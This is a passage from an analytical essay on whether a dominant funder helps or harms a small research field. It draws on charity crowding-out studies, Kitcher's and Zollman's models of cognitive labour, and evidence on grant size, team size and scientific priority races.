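The coordination problem recurred on a larger scale in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell had granted $418 million in all of 2025, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient conceded that some donors might now give elsewhere and that some of this would be rational, because GiveWell would have to fund less cost-effective projects. It called the increase a one-off surge and was betting that other funders would take over later.

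Donors disagreed about how to respond. In *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a forum discussion, one participant argued that the money freed everyone else to support other organisations for a year. Another replied that GiveWell's grantmaking would grow if donors gave more. That is true only if GiveWell can find and assess enough further projects. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* reports that GiveWell itself told donors they could reasonably pause until they saw whether it spent its reserves.

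When small donors pay for a project that a large funder would otherwise have supported, the large funder's money can still fund something else. The same forum post describes a grant for malaria nets to which small donors contributed $57.9 million, which let GiveWell and Coefficient keep their more flexible money for other projects. Earlier in 2026 GiveWell had lowered its minimum standard from eight to six times its cost-effectiveness benchmark. If a donor pays for a project at eight times the benchmark and thereby frees money for one at six times, the gift achieves three quarters of what the donor supposed, which is a modest loss. The loss would be much larger in a small field whose second-best project is poor, or if the large funder kept the money.

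Coefficient Giving now aims for its last dollar to GiveWell to do as much good as its last dollar elsewhere. This brings back some of the offsetting that GiveWell once tried to avoid, because when other donors give GiveWell less, better projects remain unfunded and Coefficient has more reason to give. Coefficient's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) lists such a shortfall as one of the smaller reasons for the original commitment. GiveWell had expected to raise $421 million from other donors in 2024 but raised $307 million.

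### Charities that stop asking

Displacement is hard to measure because the same event can raise everyone's giving. After a hurricane, governments and private donors both send more money to relief charities, so a naive comparison would suggest that grants attract gifts. Researchers therefore look for an *instrument*, something that changes the grants but affects gifts only through them. In Abigail Payne's early study of US charities, using an instrument raised the estimate of crowding out from zero to about 50%.

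Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, applied this method to tax returns from 8,062 US charities between 1985 and 2002, most of them in social services. A $1,000 government grant reduced private giving by $727. This happened because charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which reduced donations by $772. Donors hardly reacted to the grant itself, and would have given $45 more if fundraising had stayed constant. Including the money saved on fundraising, a charity gained $410 from each $1,000 grant.

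These figures describe charities that actively raise funds. Andreoni and Payne started with more than 41,000 organisations and removed, among others, those that never reported any fundraising and those with only one year of fundraising costs. Removing the second group strongly affected the estimates. But with data on more than 13,000 Canadian charities, Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, again found that gifts from individuals would rise with government grants if fundraising spending stayed the same. According to Andreoni's overview, total crowding out in Canada was close to 100%, and 64% of it came from reduced fundraising.

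Once a research group has a large grant, its director may stop applying for others, and other funders then give it less without having decided to. A large funder can easily counter this by requiring the group to keep raising money elsewhere. That requirement wouldn't help if other funders had left because they thought the work was already paid for.

### Federal research money in the United States

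Studies of university research mostly find that funding from one source attracts money from others. In *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016) followed 3,460 pairings of a field with a university, such as chemistry at one university, across 266 US universities from 2010 to 2014. A 1% rise in federal funding was associated with increases of 0.411% in funding from nonprofits, 0.468% from industry and 0.217% from state and local government.

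The effect is smaller in dollars than in percentage terms because federal funding is much larger than industry or nonprofit funding. For an average life-science field at a public university, a 1% increase in federal funding is about $224,000. The corresponding increases are $8,900 from industry and $12,800 from nonprofits, which together come to less than 10 cents per additional federal dollar.

Lanahan and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They used earlier funding levels as instruments, and their results failed a standard test of whether those instruments were valid, though that test is weak with so many instruments. A promising discovery could still have attracted every kind of funder at once. They also found no reliable effect for mathematics and computer science as a whole, although the best-funded quarter of those fields had the largest effects of all.

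*Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* estimates the causal effect at 33 cents of other money per federal dollar. This estimate and the dollar figures from Lanahan and colleagues both suggest that federal grants attract some other money, but neither suggests that a grant attracts nearly as much as it provides.

One probable reason that grants attract money in universities but displace it in charities is that other funders of universities want different things. A company that hopes to develop a drug doesn't regard a federal grant for basic biology as a replacement for its own spending, and may need the biology first. Academics also tend to keep applying for grants after they win one.

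Recent cuts in US federal science funding show the limits of private money as a replacement for public money. If federal money had been displacing private money on a large scale, foundations should now be replacing much of what was cut. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* quotes Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Moore Foundation, who said that foundations can "fill gaps, not gulfs". Foundations and other nonprofits supplied about 15% of the money for research at US universities and nonprofit institutes in 2023, so they couldn't replace most of the rest.

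### Grants as certificates of quality

Small donors rarely have time to assess a research group, but they can see who else has funded it. Suppose that 30% of groups in a field are good, and that a large funder approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A group it approves then has a 63% chance of being good. That may well persuade a donor who wouldn't have backed a group with a 30% chance.

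Several findings fit this account. Federal grants attracted more additional money at lower-ranked universities and those with less past funding, which other funders presumably knew less about. In Britain, Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith analysed more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants from 2002 to 2005, comparing charities that won with others that had similar scores but didn't. Winning raised a charity's total income well beyond the year of the award, and the evidence of crowding in was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million.

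Newer evidence suggests that a funder can bring other money to groups it has turned down. In *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)?*, Hungerman, Harrison and Li (2026) studied a $100 million competition whose sponsor gave some of the losers publicity, introductions and advice. That support brought in more than $40 million over the following years and substantially improved later fundraising for the smaller charities. The publicity may have certified the charities to other donors, but the introductions and advice could have helped as well, and the result is encouraging for a dominant organisation either way.

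The certificate also hurts groups without one. In the example, a group that the funder has assessed and rejected has only a 10% chance of being good, down from 30%. If the funder never assessed the group, the missing grant carries no information, but outsiders often can't tell whether it did. When a field has only one respected funder, a single misjudgement may also deprive a group of most of the other money, whereas in a field with ten, the group could still try the other nine. The funder could prevent some of this harm by publishing a list of what it has and hasn't assessed, as Hoffman proposed.

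Some donors give their money to the large funder to distribute. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025. This counts as crowding in if those donors would otherwise have given less to the same fields, but it adds no independent judgement about which groups to fund.

### Fields with few funders

US science differs from a small field dominated by one funder, even when the largest funder's share is similar. According to the Science Philanthropy Alliance, the federal government paid for 51% of basic research at US universities and nonprofit institutions in 2023. Coefficient's estimated share of AI safety grants for 2026 is close to that. But federal money comes through several agencies, and the rest comes from universities, companies, states and foundations with their own aims. In a small field, the other funders may want exactly what the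 dominant one wants, which would give them more reason to leave the work to it.

Other funders in a small field are more likely than ordinary donors to know the large funder's plans. Andreoni and Payne note that ordinary donors may not learn about a charity's government grants until after they have given, which helps explain why those donors barely reacted. A dozen professional funders who read each other's announcements are much closer to the neutrality model, which assumes that donors know what others give. Direct displacement could therefore be considerable in a small field, even though it was close to zero across the 8,000 charities in Andreoni and Payne's study.

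Crowding in may be weaker too, because there is less money to attract. Suppose the dominant funder gives $80 million and everyone else together gives $10 million. If the dominant funder gives 1% more, or $800,000, and the others respond by giving 0.4% more, they add $40,000, or 5 cents per extra dollar. New funders could enter, as some have in AI safety, and make the response much larger. The university studies measured changes in what existing kinds of funders gave, so their results can't be used to predict that.

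A small field can't supply thousands of cases to average over, but its funders can check what happened to the projects they turned down. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes such a check on bed net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered funding but didn't. Other funders paid for some of them, and GiveWell lowered its estimate of the foundation's impact to allow for such cases. Rejected projects aren't a random sample, because funders rarely reject the best ones. The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security was a much larger test of whether other funders would step in.

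## Models of how to divide researchers among approaches

A well-funded field can still put nearly all its money into one approach. Philosophers of science call the distribution of researchers among rival approaches the *division of cognitive labour*. Their models count researchers by approach rather than by employer. A dominant organisation matters in these models because it can decide, or at least influence, which approach researchers take.

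### Kitcher's problem

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule as quickly as possible. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess at structures and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with crystallography, so every chemist chooses it. But only model-building could have worked, and the chemists "are still working on the problem". None of them chose badly given what they knew, but the group would have done better if a few had built models.

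Something similar happened in geology in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. This counted heavily against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, worked on the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks the field was better off for having them, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable.

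Kitcher gives each method a *return function*, p(n), which is its chance of success with n researchers working on it. The chance is zero with nobody, rises as people join and levels off at a maximum that depends on the method. One version is

p(n) = P(1 − e^(−kn)),

where P is the maximum and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two functions. That sum is highest when one more researcher would add as much to either method. If the last person on the first method would add more to the second, the community gains by moving them. With N researchers in all, setting the two marginal gains equal puts

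n = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k

of them on the first method. The more promising method gets more than half of the researchers, but it should get all of them only if ln P₁ − ln P₂ is at least kN. Splitting is therefore best when the field is large, the methods respond quickly to extra people or the two are about equally promising. Other things being equal, the smallest fields have the best case for concentrating on one approach.

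### Ten researchers and two methods

In a hypothetical field of ten researchers, n people working on the first of two methods succeed with probability 0.6(1 − 0.8ⁿ), and n people working on the second succeed with probability 0.4(1 − 0.8ⁿ). Unlike Kitcher's methods, these two are independent, so both might work, although a second success adds nothing.

| On the first method | On the second | Chance that at least one succeeds |
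|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.536 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.558 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.571 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.577 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.574 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.564 |

A researcher working alone has a 12% chance of success with the first method and an 8% chance with the second. If ten people each pick the method with the better chance, they all pick the first, and their combined chance of success is about 54%. The best split puts seven people on the first method and three on the second, for a combined chance of about 58%. The seventh person on the first method raises that method's chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, and would raise the second method's by 2.3 if they switched.

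Splitting the field gains only four points, but the split doesn't need to be exactly right. Even putting four people on the first method and six on the second beats putting all ten on the first. The gain is much larger under Kitcher's assumption that only one method can work. His formula then gives 5.9 people on the first method, and a split of six and four succeeds with probability 0.68. A second approach helps most when it works in the cases where the first fails, as with the newcomer who used a different method from the incumbent.

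Now suppose that neither method has any chance of success with fewer than eight people, perhaps because each needs a large instrument or a full clinical trial. With eight or more, the same formulas apply. In a field of ten, a seven-three split now gives no chance of success, an eight-two split gives 0.50, and putting all ten on the first method still gives 0.54, so it is best to concentrate. This remains true until the field has sixteen researchers, enough to staff both methods. Putting eight on each then gives 0.67, compared with 0.58 for all sixteen on the first. A field that was right to concentrate when it had ten researchers may therefore do better to divide them once it has grown.

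Kitcher considers a smoother version of this case, in which returns grow slowly at first, speed up once a method has a critical mass of people and then level off. If getting the full return from one method would take the whole workforce or more, everyone should join the better method. If it would take less than half the workforce, the field should staff both methods fully.

### Credit as a way to spread people out

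In most fields nobody assigns scientists to methods, so Kitcher asked whether scientists acting selfishly would divide themselves among methods. If the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, each chemist's chance falls as more people use the same method. If all ten researchers in the example use the first method, each has a 5.4% chance of the prize. Someone who switched to the second would have a 5.9% chance, even if a coin toss decided the prize when both methods worked.

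Michael Strevens used this idea to explain the *priority rule*, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets little or nothing, however close they were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of allocating people and money among research programmes. Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme called Marge, which rewards scientists for what they add to their own project's chance of success. Both schemes draw some scientists to the less promising project, but the priority rule keeps more scientists on the more promising one. Strevens thinks this is closer to the best allocation.

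In the ten-researcher example, the priority rule keeps too many researchers on one method. With a single prize and a coin toss for ties, nine settle on that method and one on the other. This gives a 0.558 chance of success, about half of the possible gain over having all ten on the same method. Marge leads to a split of six and four, with a chance of 0.574. If each successful method earned its own prize, the researchers would settle at seven and three, the split a planner would want. Credit therefore spreads people out, but how well depends on details that no one designed for that purpose.

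The result also depends on how much scientists know about each other's work. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, objected that Kitcher and Strevens assume every scientist knows what all the others are working on. They simulated 500 researchers under Marge, choosing between two projects that differed only in difficulty, and varied how many colleagues' choices each researcher could see. As the researchers saw less, more of them chose the easier project, because they didn't know how crowded it was and overestimated what they would add to it. When they could see only the colleagues fairly close to them, none worked on the harder project.

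Muldoon and Weisberg object that scientists don't know what everyone else is doing, but accept that people in some very small fields may know. This objection is therefore weakest in the fields where a dominant organisation matters most, unless that organisation keeps its plans secret. They also object that scientists rarely agree on how each project's chances depend on the number of people working on it. When they let the 500 researchers disagree about how difficult the projects were, up to 12% ended up on the wrong project, always the easier one. With 50 researchers, even slight disagreement put about 17% on the wrong project, this time the harder one. A small field may therefore have too many people on the difficult approach, whereas the usual worry is that it has too few.

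The priority rule has other drawbacks. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) points out that the case for the rule assumes findings can be replicated, yet the rule discourages replication because it rewards coming second so little. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the rule seems less fair once one considers how news of a discovery spreads. In a field with one famous laboratory, news of that laboratory's discoveries will probably spread furthest.

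Prize-seekers also stay on a crowded method when the alternative needs a minimum number of people, since nobody will switch to work alone on a method that needs eight. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this problem because they can move a whole group at once, and concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. This is an argument for large organisations, since an employer of eight people can assign them all to the second method at any time, without each having to wait for the others to switch.

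### Zollman's network model

In Kitcher's model, researchers know from the start how promising each method is. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), they have to find this out as they work, and may agree on the wrong answer too soon. The simplest version of Zollman's model, published in 2007, has four steps.

1. Each researcher can use treatment A, which is known to work half the time, or a new treatment, B. In fact B works slightly more often. The researchers know only that its success rate is either a little above or a little below one half, and each starts with a random degree of belief that it is above.
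2. In every round, each researcher uses the treatment they think better, a fixed number of times.
3. They see their own results and those of the researchers they are connected to, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
4. The rounds continue until everyone uses A, or until everyone is nearly certain that B is better.

Using A gives no information about B. If every researcher goes back to A, nobody collects the evidence that could show the mistake, and the community keeps using the worse treatment.

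This can happen by bad luck. Suppose B works 60% of the time, and a researcher thinks its success rate is either 60% or 40%, with a 0.6 probability that it is 60%. The researcher tries B ten times, and it works four times. That result is 2.25 times as likely if the rate is 40% as it is if the rate is 60%, so the probability the researcher gives to 60% falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the researcher tries A in the next round. With a true rate of 60%, B works four or fewer times in ten tries about one time in six.

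If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad early results can persuade the whole community to drop approach B at once. If the researchers form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, some will probably miss the bad run and continue with B, and their results can later persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that researchers in the ring took longer to agree but were more often right. This kind of variety is called *transient diversity* because it lasts long enough for researchers to test each approach and then gives way to agreement. Researchers with extreme initial beliefs can also provide it, because a few bad results don't change their minds. But researchers who have extreme beliefs and also see few of each other's results may never agree.

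Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). In the original simulations B worked 50.1% of the time, so it was barely better than A. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as the community grew. With 100 researchers and B back at 50.1%, the fully connected network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring always reached it but took 1,977 rounds, nearly 100 times as many, for a gain of less than one percentage point.

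Less communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time and the options are hard to tell apart. Many small fields fit this description, so the result may matter more there than in science as a whole. However, Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that hiding data is the right response to having too little of it. They would rather some researchers persisted with an unpopular option, or that everyone required stronger evidence before abandoning an option, since both let everyone use all the results.

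In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, Zollman (2025) similarly concludes that diversity helps with hard problems but does little for easy ones, which people tend to solve anyway. In several experiments, groups of people searching for good solutions sometimes did better when they saw less of each other's work.

The survey also covers models in which people get no new evidence and only average their opinions with those of their contacts. The group then gives too much weight to whoever has the most contacts, and some experiments have found the same bias in real people. This is harmless only if the best-connected people are also the most reliable. If everyone in a small field listens to one organisation, its early guesses will get more weight than the evidence supports, unless its judgement is reliable enough to justify its influence.

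### The streetlight experiment

The researchers in Zollman's model abandon a good option because of misleading results. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) show in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that accurate results can also stop people exploring. They named the effect after the parable of a person who searches for something under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

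Their model has two periods and a set of projects, each with a low, medium or high value that nobody knows until someone tries it. Everyone then learns its value, and any number of people can use the same project without reducing that value. In an example with five people and five projects, each project has a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 20% chance of being worth 50 and a 20% chance of being worth 100. With no information, the five people each try a different project in the first period and earn 30 each on average. In the second period they all move to the best project found, which is worth about 80 on average, so each person expects about 110 in total.

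Now suppose everyone knows at the start that one particular project is worth 50. Exploring another project means giving up 20 on average in the first period for a 20% chance of gaining 50 in the second, an average gain of only 10. Nobody explores, and each person ends up with 100. If one person explored anyway, they would lose 10 on average, while each of the other four would gain 10. Exploration is a public good, like the charities in the neutrality model, and people leave it to others for the same reason.

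Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in December 2024, in which groups of players chose among five options over two periods. Some groups knew the value of one option beforehand. When that option had a medium value, the group's total payoff was 5% lower than with no information, and the group was 56% less likely to find the best outcome. Knowing about a low-value option made no significant difference, and knowing about a high-value one helped. The loss in payoff was small because the medium option was quite good. The same effect would therefore do little harm in a field where steady progress is the main aim, but a great deal in one that needs a breakthrough.

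They found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If researchers had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, that disease was 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough afterwards than one where the early leads had all been poor. A moderately promising gene delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. Such diseases might differ in other ways, so the study also used the fact that genes shared with laboratory mice are cheaper to study and tend to be studied first, whether or not they matter most for the disease, and this comparison confirmed the result. After a moderately promising find, researchers tried fewer new genes.

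A dominant organisation's first decent result could have the same effect on a small field, where everyone hears about it and many can build on it immediately. Publishing the result is still useful, and Hoelzemann and colleagues don't recommend secrecy. In their experiment, the effect weakened when people who followed others to a project earned less from it. Competition for credit can deter newcomers from a race they expect to lose, but it may therefore also push researchers away from the project everyone else has chosen.

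### One funder or many

If individual researchers explore too little, someone else has to pay them to explore more. A single large funder seems well placed to do this. It can see most of the field's proposals, give most of its money to the leading approach, and reserve a fixed share for others. It can also make long grants to laboratories that would need years to retrain or re-equip, and compensate people for working on something that will probably fail. Where experts disagree about what is promising, it can choose among the sound proposals by lottery, which helps because reviewers tend to prefer safe and familiar work.

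Funding can keep an unpopular approach going without the side effects of other ways of preserving diversity. Restricting communication wastes data and is hard to enforce. In the models, stubbornness, mild confirmation bias and distrust between groups can also sustain an unpopular approach, but at higher levels they tend to leave a community permanently divided, and it would not be sensible to ask scientists to reason badly for the good of the field.

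A single organisation can also have its own teams work independently. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which made the first image of a black hole, had four teams make images from the same data using different methods, with no contact until they were ready to compare results. The teams produced similar images, and their isolation made it less likely that they had copied each other's mistakes.

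But a funder that could preserve diversity may choose not to. The table extends the ten-researcher example by assuming that each funder has a 70% chance of correctly judging the first method to be better. It compares one funder that pays for all ten researchers with ten funders that each pay for one researcher and judge independently.

| Who decides | Chance of success, no minimum | Chance of success, at least eight needed |
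|---|---|---|
| One funder that deliberately splits seven and three | 0.58 | 0 |
| One funder that puts everyone on its favourite | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ten funders that each back their favourite | 0.57 | 0.20 |

If a method needs no minimum number of researchers, a single funder gets the best results by funding both methods and the worst by funding only one. Ten funders come within a percentage point of the best split without a plan, because their disagreements spread researchers across both methods. If each method needs at least eight researchers, the same disagreements usually leave both short of people, and one funder with a strong opinion does more than twice as well as ten funders.

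So the case for a central funder is strongest where a method needs many people or expensive equipment. Elsewhere, it depends on whether the funder will pay for work it expects to fail. The case for many funders depends on their judging independently. If ten funders rely on the same advisers and all reach the same conclusion, they do no better than one funder backing its favourite, and they cost more to run. (Having many funders also makes it likelier that at least one backs a project the rest consider harmful, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.)

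These models assume that a funder knows whether returns diminish gradually or appear only above a critical mass, but the funder has to guess, and measurements from other fields are only a rough guide. Hedging across approaches is safer if the estimates are very uncertain and small groups can achieve something, but it wastes the whole budget if they can achieve nothing.

### What the models leave out

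The models count two approaches as different if they have different names, but approaches within one organisation may share a premise that nobody there questions. Suppose both methods in the ten-researcher example depend on an assumption that is 80% likely to be true, while each method's overall chance of success stays the same. With a seven-three split, the chance that at least one method succeeds is then 0.55 instead of 0.58, so more than half of the benefit of splitting disappears. A dominant organisation that funds ten approaches may have less diversity than it thinks if a few people with the same background beliefs chose all ten.

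Kitcher's models also fix the number of researchers, which Kitcher admits is unrealistic. A dominant organisation can draw people into the field or put them off. If a planner improves the split among ten researchers but discourages two others from joining, the field may end up worse off. Ten people split seven and three have about a 0.58 chance of success, compared with 0.56 for twelve people all on the first method and 0.62 for twelve split eight and four.

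These models also leave out researchers' careers. Researchers in the models can switch methods freely, while real researchers have spent years learning a technique and need another job if it fails. In the seven-three split, the first method succeeds 47% of the time and the second 20%, so the three people on the second are taking a much larger risk for the sake of the field. If their method fails and the field has several employers, one of them may value what they learned. If there is only one, their next job depends on whether that organisation takes into account that it asked them to take the risk.

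The models also assume that researchers report their beliefs and findings honestly. A researcher who needs the dominant organisation's approval for their next grant or contract has a reason to play down doubts about its preferred method. The organisation then hears more agreement than there is, overestimates the method's chance of success and sees less need to pay for an alternative.

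## Evidence on large grants, large teams and duplicated work

A funder deciding whether to concentrate its money would want to know whether ten researchers achieve more in one well-funded group than in several small ones. Supporters of concentration expect researchers in a large group to share expensive equipment, improve each other's work and duplicate less of it. They also hope that a large group can take on projects too big for a small one. Economists and other researchers have measured parts of this, but mostly by comparing individual scientists, papers or projects, because there are thousands of these to compare and far fewer small fields.

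### Returns to larger grants

Most studies comparing grant size with scientific performance have not found that output grows faster than funding, as it should if a large group's advantages are real. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 20 years of research and found nineteen such studies. In seventeen of them, larger grants brought diminishing returns, no detectable benefit or worse results. The other two found that better-funded scientists did better, but didn't test whether the gains shrink at some point.

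Some of these results count against large grants more than others. Diminishing returns mean that the second million dollars buys less than the first, but it still buys something. The point where returns start to fall varies widely. Among 2,938 grants from one NIH institute, a laboratory's output rose only modestly once its annual funding passed about $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. At another NIH institute, diminishing returns set in at about $4.5 million for a whole grant, and very small grants also did badly.

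Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 researchers funded by Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They assumed that a researcher's output is aFᵇ, where F is funding and a is a constant. If b is 1, doubling the grant doubles the output. If b is below 1, two half-size grants to equally able researchers produce 2^(1−b) times as much as one full-size grant. The table applies this formula to their estimates of b.

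| | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| b for number of papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Change in papers if two researchers split the grant | +52% | +12% | +53% |
| b for citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Change in citations if two researchers split the grant | +18% | −9% | +21% |

Splitting grants looks clearly better for the number of papers in two of the disciplines. For citations, none of the three estimates of b differs significantly from 1, so large and small grants could have done equally well per dollar. Excluding animal biologists with less than about $25,000 a year also raises b for papers from 0.40 to 0.98. The safest reading is that large grants did no better per dollar, which is a weaker claim than Fortin and Currie's.

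Their evidence on researchers' best papers is more striking. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect 58% more citations for their best paper than one with an average grant. But a funder that splits the money between two researchers can count the better of their two best papers. On average, the best paper by the researcher with the double grant had 14% fewer citations than that paper. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers, so supporting a second researcher gives the funder another chance of finding someone exceptional.

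Fortin and Currie's estimates understate the returns to total funding if researchers also have money from elsewhere. For example, if everyone has $30,000 from another source, doubling a $30,000 council grant raises a researcher's total by only half. Fortin and Currie argue that outside money would change their conclusion only if researchers with small council grants tended to get more of it, but in this example everyone gets the same amount. The problem matters for a field with one funder, because there is no other source and the funder needs to know the returns to total funding. However, researchers whose grants increased between the two four-year periods did not publish more as a result, on average, which is hard to explain if a lack of money was limiting their output.

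This evidence doesn't show that a field should have many funders, since a dominant funder can give a hundred small grants as easily as ten large ones. But it would need a hundred people worth funding, and in a small field the additional researchers may be much less able than those already funded. The Canadian grants were also all far below $700,000 a year, so they are little help in judging a grant as large as Redwood Research's, which is more than $35 million a year.

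### Equipment, colleagues and very large projects

Fortin and Currie's data allow a rough test of the argument about equipment. Some of the researchers also had large grants from the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for infrastructure and major equipment. They had no more scientific impact than the other researchers. But colleagues without such a grant may have used the same equipment, so the comparison may miss much of the equipment's benefit.

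Colleagues seem to help each other, up to a point. According to Aagaard and colleagues, numerous studies suggest that groups averaging about five to eight people make the best use of research money. Groups of that size are large enough for people to learn from each other, but a field of 100 researchers could have more than a dozen of them. Studies of centres of excellence, which receive large grants to bring strong researchers together, have had mixed results. In Japan, such funding was associated with higher output in four of eight fields. A study of twelve Scandinavian centres found that groups already at the top gained less from the grant than less recognised ones. A dominant funder that keeps giving more to its best-known grantee may therefore be adding money where it has the least effect.

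Papers and citations per dollar are a poor way to judge a project that would produce nothing on half its budget. They also leave out results that nobody writes up. From 2000 to 2015 the NIH spent nearly $1 billion on the Protein Structure Initiative, which coordinated groups that determined protein structures by experiment. These structural-genomics groups, and similar ones abroad, aimed to cover as wide a variety of proteins as possible. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, report that the groups contributed nearly 15,000 structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and that this made later structures easier to solve. In Hill and Stein's sample, only 19% of the groups' structures had a published paper, compared with 83% of other structures. Most studies of grant size would therefore have missed most of what the groups produced.

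### Team size and disruption

A well-known argument against large teams is that their work is less original. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that large teams tend to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often produce work that replaces what came before.

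For papers, they took the number of authors as the size of the team and measured originality with the *disruption index*, which Funk and Owen-Smith had introduced in 2017. The idea is that if a paper replaces earlier work, later authors will cite it without citing the papers it built on. The index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. It runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and twelve cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2.

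Wu, Wang and Evans found that, on average, the index fell as teams grew. This held across disciplines and decades, and also when they compared papers by the same author or excluded self-citations. Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, that funders should back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". Owen-Smith told The Scientist that science needs large teams to strengthen ideas and small ones to take risks.

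The index has a serious flaw, however, because it depends on how many references a paper lists. Suppose the new paper in the example had cited more earlier work. Three of the six papers that cited only the new paper might also cite one of the added references, and another twenty papers might cite an added reference but not the new paper. The index would then be (3 − 5)/40, or −0.05, although the new paper's contribution is the same. Large teams tend to list more references, which lowers their scores.

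Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli held the number of references and citations constant and found that larger teams scored slightly higher on the disruption index. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, attributed this to Petersen and colleagues counting only five years of citations. Lin and colleagues got the same result with five years, but larger teams again scored lower when they counted about ten years or more. They attributed the change to other scientists being slower to notice small teams' best work.

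Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, dealt with the flaw differently. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those in single-author papers, and recalculated the index. Larger teams then scored higher, whether Huang and Xie counted two years of citations, thirty years or all of them. So the short citation period can't be the whole explanation.

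Huang and Xie also proposed a new score, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. They tested it on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers. The new score ranked a breakthrough above an ordinary paper 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the list, while the original index did so 26 to 79% of the time. The average new score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

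That is a strong case against the old index, but the new score may partly measure popularity. If 90 other papers cite a reference and none of them cites the new paper, the new paper's score against that reference depends on how often the new paper is cited. With 10 citations, the score is 10/100, or 0.1. With 900, it is 900/990, or 0.91. Prize-winning papers attract many citations, and larger teams' papers tend to get more than average, so popularity could explain part of both results. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, and they studied only papers, not patents or software.

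The 2019 finding is therefore too uncertain to justify breaking up a large organisation, and the new finding doesn't justify building one. Both concern the number of authors on a paper rather than the size of an organisation. An organisation with 500 staff could publish only three-author papers, and ten universities could write one paper together. Even a dominant funder could follow Evans's advice if it let its grantees work separately.

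### What it costs to come second

Separate groups may do the same work. Structural biology is a good place to study this, because two groups working on the same protein are looking for the same answer. Scientists must deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank before they publish it, but it stays hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used deposit and release dates to find 1,611 races from 1999 to 2017 in which at least two teams had finished the same structure before any of the results were public. About 5% of all projects were in such a race.

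The losers still received much of the credit. Their papers were only 2.6% less likely than the winners' to be published, though nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. They received 21% fewer citations, which left them with 44% of the pair's total. Losing scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and the drop was larger for novices (34%) than for veterans (16%).

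Citations depended on reputation as well as on which laboratory finished first. A well-known laboratory got 65% of the citations when it beat a little-known one, but the little-known laboratory got only 46% when it won. A newcomer is therefore probably right to expect less credit than a famous incumbent for the same result.

Structural biologists greatly overestimated the danger, though. In a survey of 822 of them, the average respondent put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%, and expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations. If potential newcomers to other fields are as pessimistic, some are avoiding competition with a dominant organisation because they overestimate both the chance of being beaten and how much they would lose.

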